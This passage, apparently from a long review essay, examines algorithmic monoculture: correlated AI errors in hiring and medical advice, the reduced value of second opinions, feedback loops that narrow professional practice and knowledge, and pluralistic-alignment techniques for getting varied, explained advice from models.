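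In one set of experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than systems trained on different data. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model to each task. Two hospitals that use products based on one company's model may therefore fail the same patients or different ones.

The best field evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers using online games. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so most positions shared a model with at least one other. On average, the models rejected 42 percent of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent failed the screening for all four, compared with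 the roughly 3 percent expected if each position had independently rejected 42 percent. The researchers' own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed rate. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent failed every screening.

For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies' rejections overlapped no more than expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the excess overlap may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

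The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant might fail everywhere even if every employer judged her separately. Pymetrics also kept each person's game results for 330 days, so later applications partly reused earlier results. The data show that the screenings were not independent, but they don't show how many of the excluded applicants deserved a job.

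The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but people applying to a realistic range of jobs needed 25 applications to bring their chance of failing every screening below 0.1 percent. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Whether such exclusion wrongs anyone is a separate question. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that a single arbitrary decision usually does not. Suppose an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it does not serve the employer's own goal of finding good workers. To show that it wrongs her, a rejected applicant would have to claim that the employer owes it to her to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. (Discrimination and broken promises are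 wrong for other reasons.)

When many employers apply the same rule, an applicant it rejects loses access to a large part of working life. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale requires a justification, and that an arbitrary rule can't be justified even on the weak ground that it helps employers find good workers.

Different companies can also end up with the same arbitrary rule. One system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognize the word "PORTABLE", which a portable scanner stamped on its images, because patients scanned that way were more likely to have the disease. Developers who train on the same few medical datasets may build the same accidental rule into competing products.

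The defense of a single arbitrary decision applies poorly to the professions. An employer owes a job applicant little, but doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients competent care, so even one arbitrary decision is already a wrong. Shared advice makes that wrong worse by removing the usual remedy, which is to consult someone else.

Hedden and Raghavan reject the exclusion argument in the case of hiring. When a firm turns down the runner-up, the next firm can hire her, and the number of jobs determines how many people remain without one. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't hold if each decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed standard, since several different algorithms would then accept more people in total than one shared algorithm. They leave medicine to future work.

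Much of medicine resembles that case. The number of pneumonia diagnoses isn't fixed, so if every doctor overlooks the same patient, nobody else is diagnosed in her place. Scarcity therefore strengthens one of the two main arguments about monoculture and weakens the other. When options are scarce, as in hiring, a shared algorithm can lower the quality of the choices but doesn't increase the number of people who go without. Most diagnosis and treatment isn't scarce in this way, so the competitive loss disappears and exclusion becomes a more serious risk.

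Shared advice can exclude people from options they want even when each recommendation is defensible. A woman with localized breast cancer who wants a lumpectomy can look for another surgeon if the first recommends only mastectomy. If every surgeon takes the same default from a model, she may find no one who suggests a lumpectomy.

### What a second opinion is worth

The patient in that example is using a second opinion to find an alternative, but a second opinion is also a check for error. If two advisers are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that one is right when the other is wrong is

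(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

When both repeat the same model's answer, *r* is 1 and the chance is zero. Their agreement also adds no evidence that the answer is right. If two independent advisers are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and they agree, the chance that they are right rises to 94 percent. If both copied the same answer, it stays at 80 percent.

Using a different model as the second adviser helps, but less than that model's accuracy suggests. The table estimates the results for 1,000 cases in which the first adviser, a leading model, makes 80 errors. It uses the accuracy and error correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured on tasks with two possible answers.

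| Second adviser | Accuracy | Error correlation | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first model's answer, repeated | 92% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A leading model from another company | 92% | 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| A small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 44 | 304 |
| An equally accurate, independent adviser | 92% | 0 | 74 | 74 |

The second leading model catches 40 percent of the errors, while an independent adviser of the same quality would catch 92 percent. The small model catches more errors than the second leading model because its mistakes are so different, but it raises about seven false alarms for each error it catches. A practitioner would have to investigate every alarm, and would probably soon start ignoring them. These figures come from benchmark tests, and models' errors about real clients may overlap more or less than their errors on the tests.

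Asking one model to check another's work runs into the same problem. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. This effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, since they marked correct answers as mistakes whenever they had the question wrong.

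A second doctor who consults the same model adds more than a second copy of the model would, because she examines the patient herself and may disagree with the advice. Her opinion adds less the more both doctors rely on the AI. In the example of doctors estimating a dose, averaging two opinions removes half of the error variance if neither doctor uses AI, a quarter if both move halfway toward the same advice, and 8 percent if both move 70 percent of the way. The second doctor therefore contributes most if she forms her own view before she sees the model's answer.

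On an unsettled question, a second opinion can also reveal that experts disagree. If surgeons are split 60 to 40 between two acceptable operations, a patient who consults two of them at random will hear both recommendations 48 percent of the time and learn that she has a choice. If both surgeons pass on the same model's default, she will hear the same recommendation twice and have good reason to think surgeons agree.

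## What happens to a field's learning when most practitioners follow one source

A patient who gets the same recommendation from two surgeons may not realize she had a choice. A profession can similarly lose track of an alternative, because it learns how well a treatment works from the patients who receive it.

Suppose *n* patients have the same condition. A share *p* get the treatment that an AI model recommends, and the others get an alternative. If patients' results vary equally under both treatments, with variance σ², the estimated difference between the treatments has variance

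(σ²/*n*) × (1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*))

As *p* approaches 1, the last fraction grows rapidly because the estimate for the alternative is based on fewer patients. The table shows the effect for a field that treats 20,000 patients a year, with success rates of about 60 percent.

| Share following the advice | Patients who get the alternative | Variance compared with an even split | Size of a true 2-point difference, in standard errors |
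|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 200 | 25 | 0.6 |

Researchers usually want a difference of about 2 standard errors before they rule out chance. If 99 percent of practitioners follow one source, their field would need 25 years of records to learn what an evenly split field learns in one year.

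Comparisons between treatments lose most of their precision when practitioners are close to unanimous. Moving from an even split to 80 percent choosing one option raises the variance of a comparison by about half, while moving from 95 to 99 percent nearly quintuples it. Advice in favor of a rare option can make a comparison more precise. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, the AI's advice raised the recommended treatment's share of decisions from 8 to 27 percent. With the same number of patients, that shift would cut the variance of a comparison between that treatment and all the others by more than 60 percent.

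The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that the remaining exceptions are unusual patients. If nearly every doctor follows the advice, the patients who still get the alternative will mostly be those who refused the recommended treatment or were too frail for it. Any difference in their results may come from their refusal or frailty rather than from the treatment.

### When models learn from advised practice

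Some medical AI systems depend on disagreement among doctors. They use reinforcement learning to work out from hospital records which treatments lead to the best results. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* describes one such model for sepsis. In the test data, mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment matched the model's suggestion. That comparison requires patients whose doctors did something different, so if every doctor followed the model, researchers could not test its successor the same way.

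These models often recommend choices that doctors make only some of the time. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, the learned policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death, whereas doctors had given them about 40 percent of the time. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that doctors gave no treatment about a quarter of the time, more often than any of the policies learned from their records. If doctors adopted those policies, they would leave fewer records of untreated patients, and a later model would have less evidence about when to withhold treatment.

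Language models could narrow practice through a similar loop. Suppose 60 percent of doctors use treatment A and 40 percent use B, and the two are equally good. A model trains on what these doctors write. Tuning squares the proportions, as in the earlier example of typicality bias, so the model recommends A 69 percent of the time. Half of the doctors then follow the model while the rest choose as before, and the next model trains on the result. Treatment A's share grows with each new model:

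60% → 65% → 71% → 78% → 85% → 91% → 95%

After six models, treatment B has almost disappeared, although nobody has learned anything new about either treatment. Real models also train on older text and trial results, which would slow the process. It would also be slower if doctors followed the advice less often.

Researchers have begun to test how AI-written records affect later models. Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, gave seven models hospital records that already contained AI-written summaries. The models' accounts of patients' hospital stays were slightly but consistently worse than when the records contained the same amount of copied or templated text. The models read these records but were not trained on them. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns that successive models trained on AI-generated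 data may represent less and less of the real variety of disease without the usual performance checks detecting it. It recommends that developers keep authentic clinical data in every round of training.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyzed the loop mathematically. In their model, each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages her belief with those of her contacts and of an AI. The AI's belief *a* changes according to

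*a*(next) = ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*m*

where *m* is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and a high ρ means that the AI updates slowly. An AI that updates quickly takes in beliefs it has just influenced, and amplifies groups whose members mostly listen to each other. Beyond a certain speed, developers cannot find a usable range of training weights that improves learning across all the plausible social networks. With slower updating, they can. Separate AIs, each trained on people who knew about a particular topic, always improved learning in this model, and replacing them with one general AI made learning worse on at least one topic.

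### A simulated research community

Uniform advice can slow a field's learning even if the AI knows which approach currently works best. Fazelpour and colleagues simulated this with 100 research teams, each with a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. Every possible strategy has a score. In the main results, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a change that helps one team may hurt another. The AI can advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyze data, but not on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial.

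In each round, a team has a 10 percent chance of copying the strategy of its most successful contact. Otherwise it either asks the AI or tries a change to one decision within its own expertise. A team accepts a change only if its score would rise. The AI's answer is always the best-scoring team's current choices on the ten decisions the AI covers, regardless of what the asking team has chosen for the other ten.

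Diversity here means the average number of decisions on which two teams differed, summed over the whole search. AI advice lowered it in every setting, by 25 percent on average. Nearly all the communities eventually settled on a single strategy anyway, so the advice mainly reduced transient diversity, the differences between teams before they converged.

Despite that loss, uniform advice improved the final results when the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten and teams used the AI only moderately. It helped more when teams had narrow expertise. Teams that could explore only five decisions by themselves kept a small gain to the end, while those that could explore 15 gained in the first tenth of the rounds but often finished below teams without AI. When the two sets depended heavily on each other, the advice did little good at best, and heavy use did harm.

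Fazelpour and colleagues give two reasons for these losses. Teams that take the same good advice stop searching before anyone finds something better. Teams also waste rounds on advice that doesn't suit them instead of exploring. For example, a clinic whose drug and follow-up schedule work well together gains nothing from hearing which drug the best clinic uses with a different schedule.

They then tried two remedies. In one, randomization, the AI recommended the choices of a team picked at random from the top tenth. This worked well when the two sets of decisions were completely independent, but it did not help when they were closely connected, because a random recommendation was no more likely to suit the team receiving it. Randomization still reduced diversity.

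The other remedy was a personalized AI, which looked at all ten of a team's decisions and recommended the one change that would raise the team's score most. This improved results under many more conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved diversity or slightly increased it. It was least effective where randomization worked best, apparently because teams that followed it got stuck at the nearest good solution. Results were better when the AI could recommend two changes at once, and when communities concentrated their own exploration on the decisions the AI could not handle.

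Personalized advice also involved smaller changes than uniform advice, which might have explained its success. To check, the researchers tested an AI that found the other team whose choices would work best for the team asking, then copied all ten of them. This AI also did much better than uniform advice, so an important part of the benefit came from fitting the advice to the user's situation.

The simulation favors AI in some ways. Teams can tell immediately whether a suggestion would help them, so bad advice wastes only their time. The personalized AI has access to a team's whole strategy and the true value of every change. A doctor who types three sentences about a sepsis patient gives an AI far less information, and neither the doctor nor the AI can determine for certain which treatment is better.

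### An AI that copies everyone

Fazelpour and colleagues kept the problem fixed throughout each simulation. But in professional work, new drugs, laws and diseases can make a good practice obsolete. In 1988 Alan Rogers modeled people in a changing world who either learn for themselves, which takes effort and sometimes fails, or copy someone else without that effort. Copying has an advantage while most people are learning for themselves, so it spreads until too few people are producing up-to-date knowledge and the advantage disappears. By then, the population does no better than if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

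*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people who can consult, without penalty, an AI that learns from the whole population. The best practice has a 1 percent chance of changing at each step. In the long run, about 58 percent of people followed the current best practice, the same as when everyone had to learn alone. This figure did not change when learning from the AI carried a smaller penalty or was more reliable than learning from other people.

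Collective knowledge did improve when people checked the AI's answer and, if it was wrong, learned for themselves. However, that strategy requires people to recognize wrong answers, and the clinicians in Nairobi at least partly adopted more than half of the AI's harmful ones. When the evidence is unsettled, even an expert may have no way to check.

In another version of the simulation, each use of the AI made a person 10 percent worse at learning alone. Collective knowledge then fell below the level that careful checking would otherwise have achieved. It recovered if people could also learn from each other, because they gradually stopped using the AI.

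Collins and colleagues found that an AI was harmful when it updated too rarely, especially in a fast-changing world, whereas Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found that fast updating was harmful. The findings probably differ because some people in the simulation by Collins and colleagues keep testing the world, so each update can pass on what they have found. In the model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, nobody learns anything from the world after the start, so frequent updates only recycle old beliefs. Retraining a medical AI model every month might therefore help or harm doctors' learning, depending on how much of the new text reports fresh results.

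### Knowledge collapse

People in Rogers's model learn things that others can copy, but they do not build up shared knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) make that buildup central to their model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who works hard on a case learns about her patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. In the main version of the model, AI gives advice only about the case. As that advice improves, doctors have less reason to work cases out for themselves, so they contribute less to general knowledge.

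General knowledge also becomes outdated as the world changes. If *X* is its precision, meaning how exactly people know the current state of the world, and *e* is each person's effort, then

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *ce*) + Σ²

where *c* reflects how well the community pools its findings and Σ² is the amount of change in the world.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can collapse completely when it starts low or when AI is very accurate. To see why the threshold is 4, suppose general knowledge, *X*, is already small and falls by half. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, and the reward for effort falls by a factor of √2. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers.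 With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but does not make it collapse. In both cases, AI advice makes people worse off once it becomes accurate enough, because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. Pooling people's findings more widely always helps. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar note that professional standards, such as years of compulsory medical training, make effort less elastic, so medicine may be safer than fields without them.

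Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the whole result depends on it. They also challenge the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has already added a great deal. AI could also help a busy doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that less effort produces more shared knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar did examine a version of the model in which AI generates some knowledge by itself, and found that general knowledge could still fall sharply, but not to zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, adds that the people in the model are identical and its generations don't overlap, so it leaves out older practitioners who teach younger ones.

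*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a field experiment in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface performed better while they had it, but worse afterward than students who had never used it. A tutoring version of the same model largely avoided the loss. The experiment provides some direct evidence for one step in the argument, that people can learn less when AI does the work, but it did not measure what the students contributed to anyone else's knowledge.

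### Lock-in to a false belief

A field can also go wrong while its practitioners keep collecting evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, such as how well a drug works. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she and the others already told the AI.

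Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's confidence and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. One unit of confidence in the AI adds λ₂ units to each person's confidence. When *N* − 1 people report back, the AI gains

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

units. If this number is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early measurements then outweigh everything that comes later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1.

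The theorem assumes that people never notice they are counting evidence twice. Doctors who knew that a model had learned from their own notes might discount its agreement with them. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people may give less weight to each source as the group gets larger, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 people, to see whether the same thing would happen with beliefs expressed in words. The simulated people discussed four political and social questions with an AI authority that knew only what they had told it. On every question, the group ended up near one extreme. Real people may behave differently from language models playing them.

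### What researchers have measured

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when new versions of the models replaced old ones, but the researchers could not explain why. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates showed a decline in variety, though only two were statistically significant. This is weak evidence of a loop among chatbot users in general, and it does not show whether one exists in any profession.

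*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But in equal-sized samples, papers that used AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than papers that did not. This narrowing appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with 22 percent less engagement between scientists.

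These differences do not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI, so even a large difference between the two groups would hardly affect the total. Most of the data also come from the decades before language models, when "using AI" meant analyzing data with machine learning, not asking for advice. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clustered where data were plentiful, and that funding and the original popularity of a topic were almost unrelated to this clustering. Doctors who consult a chatbot face a different pressure, though a chatbot's knowledge will also be greatest for conditions that many people have already studied.

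Programmers used to ask and answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow, a public website. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study that found questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The knowledge-collapse model would predict this drop, since a programmer who gets a private answer leaves nothing for others to read. But programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites, which a count of public questions doesn't include.

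Professional players of the board game Go have relied on a few AI programs for longer than most other professionals have. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of professional games, found that players chose the moves AI recommended much more often afterward, especially in the first 50 moves. Their average move also reduced their chance of winning by less. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) notes that earlier studies had linked AI in board games to better and more original moves, but also to convergence on fewer patterns. Its analysis of games from 1980 to 2026 found that professionals, like the programs, now sustain more complex positions, in which distant parts of the board affect each other.

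AI may not have caused all of the convergence in Go. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining before any program could beat a professional. Over the same period, a few large groups of players replaced many small ones. In the context of four centuries of recorded games, the disruption from AI was modest and brief. A study of convergence in medicine would also have difficulty isolating AI's effect, because national guidelines and shared electronic records were already making practice more alike before chatbots arrived.

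### How AI could help a field learn

AI can also lead a profession to reconsider options it has dismissed. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a fifth-line move of a kind that professionals had considered bad. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) reports an estimated chance of about one in 10,000 that a human professional would have made the move. Within months, professionals were experimenting with similar moves.

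Go suits this kind of discovery unusually well because programs can play millions of games against themselves and check who won each one, so they don't have to rely on what people already believe. This matches a result from the simulation by Collins and colleagues, in which collective knowledge improved substantially if the AI could learn from the world easily and reliably. When the AI learned easily but badly, knowledge suffered unless people checked its answers. A chatbot that has learned medicine from text is closer to an AI that copies everyone. It may combine known treatments in a new way, but it can't test the combination on a million simulated patients unless someone has built an accurate simulator.

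Even without inventing anything, AI can spread a good practice that few people use, as GPT-4's advice did in the chest pain experiment by Goh and colleagues. A good method might otherwise take decades to spread, or never spread at all, as with John Lykoudis's antibiotics for ulcers. As adoption climbs from 5 to 95 percent, the field passes through an even split, when it can compare the old and new practices most precisely. If the field records results during that period, it may learn whether the advice was right before everyone has taken it.

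Shared systems could also make it easier to collect results. Suppose the alternative treatment raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, and each hospital treats 200 suitable patients a year. The table shows how long it would take to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

| Share following the advice | Patients needed | One hospital alone | 100 hospitals pooling their records |
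|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 15 years | 2 months |
| 95% | 15,800 | 79 years | 9 to 10 months |
| 99% | 76,000 | 380 years | 4 years |

A hundred hospitals that pooled their records would detect a difference between two treatments sooner, even with 99 percent of patients receiving the same one, than a single hospital would with its patients split evenly. This is probably the strongest reason to think a field could converge and still learn faster than before. But the hospitals would have to link advice, treatments and results, which an ordinary chatbot does not do, and pooling doesn't solve the problem of unusual exceptions.

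Whether AI increases or reduces exploration also depends on how practitioners use it. In Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, exploration equals

*s*₀ − α*a*

where *s*₀ is the amount of exploration without AI and *a* is the amount of AI help. If the AI simply supplies an answer, α is positive and people explore less. If it suggests competing explanations for people to evaluate, α can be negative and they explore more. The model is theoretical, and its most worrying result depends on an assumption that skill at exploring is harder to rebuild once it is low. In that case, if people rely on ready answers for long enough, taking the AI away will not restore their ability to find new ones. They would need deliberate retraining, such as apprenticeships or practice in diagnosing cases before seeing the AI's answer.

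## Building models that offer more than one defensible answer

Practitioners can weigh competing options only if they know about them, and an AI model could help by presenting more than one. Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for training or prompting a model to represent several reasonable views. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three forms of it in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They did so mostly with moral and political opinions in mind, but the forms can also apply to professional advice.

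Suppose a surgeon asks a model which operation to recommend to a woman with a small, localized breast tumor. Lumpectomy with radiation and mastectomy are both accepted treatments.

### Three ways to answer the surgeon

An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so the surgeon would read about both operations. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

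Deciding which answers count as reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues accept an answer if inconclusive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The second criterion can admit bad practice. Many surgeons still performed the radical mastectomy while trials were showing that it did not help women live longer, so a model from that period using this criterion would have listed it as a reasonable option.

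A range based on opinion can also leave out good practice. One method Sorensen and colleagues suggest is to survey people and keep only the answers with enough support. A survey of American surgeons in 1950 would probably have excluded lumpectomy, despite Geoffrey Keynes's encouraging results. If AI advice makes an approach rare today, a survey could exclude it in the same way, with no new evidence against it.

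A steerable model adopts a perspective that the user requests. The surgeon could ask for the best plan for a woman who wants above all to keep her breast, or for one who lives too far from a hospital to attend radiation sessions. Steering helps users who already know the alternatives, but a surgeon who has only performed mastectomies may just ask for help planning one, and will get a competent plan for a mastectomy.

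Steering can also be superficial. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied models meant to follow a particular organization's decision process. In one field, the models' final answers were about equally accurate, even though some models followed the process much better than others. A hospital that checked only a model's recommendations might therefore not notice that the model wasn't following its policy.

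A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70 percent of surgeons recommend lumpectomy, the model recommends it 70 percent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues see this as useful for simulating surveys, but warn that such a model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. A model matched to American surgeons in 1960 would have recommended radical mastectomy almost every time. One matched to surgeons in a single region today would reproduce local habits, which Wennberg and Peters found often mattered more than what patients wanted. Each surgeon would also see only one recommendation, with no sign that others were getting a different one.

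### Random variety, fitted variety and explained variety

Two models can give equally varied advice but differ greatly in how well they serve patients. Suppose that, if well informed, 60 percent of women with this kind of tumor would choose lumpectomy and 40 percent would choose mastectomy.

| What the model does | Answers recommending lumpectomy | Patients whose preference the answer matches |
|---|---|---|
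| Always recommends lumpectomy | 100% | 60% |
| Recommends at random, 60 to 40 | 60% | 52% |
| Finds out what the patient wants, then recommends | 60% | Up to 100% |

The random model's advice matches the patient's preference 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 for lumpectomy plus 0.4 × 0.4 for mastectomy), which is worse than the 60% achieved by always recommending lumpectomy. Yet the random model and the fitted model would score as equally diverse on entropy, variance and pairwise agreement.

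Random variety also causes errors when a question has one right answer. If a model gives the right drug a probability of 85 percent, always choosing its most likely answer would be correct for every patient with that condition, while choosing randomly according to its probabilities would be wrong for 15 percent of them. Random variety mainly benefits the field, by giving similar patients different treatments that researchers can compare. A randomized trial allows the same comparison, but with the patients' consent and a record of the results.

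A model can also present both operations with the reasons for each, such as the trade-off between keeping the breast and avoiding radiation. The surgeon can check those reasons against what she knows about the patient, including facts she didn't give the model. Even if every surgeon got the same answer, their patients could still have different operations, each for a good reason.

However, explanations take time to read, and the specialists in the trial by Tao and colleagues spent only seconds on each AI report. A list of options can also steer practitioners toward a mistake, as it did in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues when the AI listed poor treatments.

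### Asking a model for several answers

The easiest way to get more variety is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues, who traced repetitive answers partly to raters' preference for familiar text, designed a technique called Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. They reason that a model asked for one answer gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution gives something closer to the spread in its training text.

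In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as an ordinary request did, according to software that compares meanings. Human raters also scored pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 with the ordinary request and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling, but asking for five jokes without probabilities raised the score almost as much, to 2.93. The probabilities mattered more for stories, which scored 2.74 with the ordinary request, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with Verbalized Sampling.

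*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models on simple questions with many correct answers and reported weaker results for Verbalized Sampling. Across 100 answers, GPT-4o produced 93 percent of the known answers when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 78 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

The measured loss in accuracy is small, but the tests were easy. On questions such as "Name a US state", Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the answers remained correct, and they report no loss on separate tests of factual accuracy and safety. The basic version of the technique somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, though less in larger models. These results don't show what happens when the fourth or fifth answer on a list is a treatment that could harm someone.

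The probabilities could also mislead a professional. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for US states this way, its stated probabilities closely followed how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. A surgeon who reads "lumpectomy, 70 percent" might think this is the chance that lumpectomy is the better choice, when the number may mostly reflect how often people have written about lumpectomy.

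### Varied wording and varied advice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five other ways to reword a request, asking 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics. One prompt told the model to avoid clichés, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective prompt told it to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Each rewording raised the measured diversity in roughly 80 to 90 percent of comparisons, and the poet prompt more than tripled one measure of how many independent ways the answers varied.

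The number of distinct ideas barely changed. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the main idea of each answer, then calculated how many equally common ideas would give the same entropy. The result was 3.3 with the ordinary request and 4.0 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers that the labeling model could classify. But the share it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent, which makes both results hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues did not determine whether the answers to the reworded requests were good.

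More varied wording does not guarantee more varied advice. Ten surgeons could get ten differently written arguments for a mastectomy, and a measure based on text similarity might count that as success.

The same kind of measure can also miss breadth within a single answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that two changes largely explained the reported drop in diversity after models were tuned to be helpful. Tuned models left out irrelevant material, and they wrote longer answers that combined several of the base model's answers. If every answer covers both operations, the answers will look alike, but each surgeon will know more about her options. To tell whether advice has narrowed, researchers need to count the options within each answer as well as the differences between answers.

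Someone also has to change the prompt. Jiang and colleagues favor changes in training partly because users would not have to configure anything. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can build better prompts into their products. Either approach would help a surgeon who doesn't know to ask for alternatives.

### Training on answers that differ

Preference tuning depends on people choosing among candidate answers, so raters can't steer a model toward an option they never see. If four candidates all recommend lumpectomy, surgeons can show which wording they like but not whether some would have preferred mastectomy.

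Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this problem for everyday requests such as travel tips. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same requests. People differed widely in whether they preferred answers that reflected traditional or secular values, and that emphasized security or self-expression. The models' answers in English nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and aligned with only 41 percent of people's preferences. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values in the answers.

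When researchers drew four answers independently from one model, as developers usually do, on average 15 percent of the sets included an answer with traditional values. That share rose to 60 percent when they asked the model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values", and the share with an answer emphasizing security rose from 30 to 53 percent.

They then trained models to favor each of these values in turn, and had a judge model compare the new answers with the original model's. Models trained on independently drawn candidates, even from 21 different models, did little better than chance. Models trained on candidates that one model had written to differ from each other won about 70 to 90 percent of the comparisons. This is strong evidence that the choice of candidates limits what a model can learn, though the same judge model picked the preferred answers for training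 and graded the results. Because each model learned to favor one value, the experiment supports steerable pluralism more than it supports a model that sets out several views at once.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see where people disagree. Raters explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. A profession could collect the same kind of data from its members. The explanations might be the most useful part, because they could show whether two surgeons disagree about the evidence or are picturing different patients.

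Developers can also train a model directly on a population's answers. Sorensen and colleagues found that ordinary tuning usually moved models away from the distribution of people's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows that further training can restore lost variety. Before this training, three of four small models repeated their own answers about 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people in national surveys gave the same answer. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate.

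A model can match the amount of variety in people's answers without matching the answers themselves. Two people agree 68 percent of the time in a population split 80 to 20, and also in one split 20 to 80. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two more ways a good overall score can hide a serious failure. In the first, the model drops a rare answer. If people split 70, 20 and 10 percent among three options and the model's answers split 70, 30 and 0, only a tenth of its answers are misplaced, but it never gives the option that one person in ten supports.

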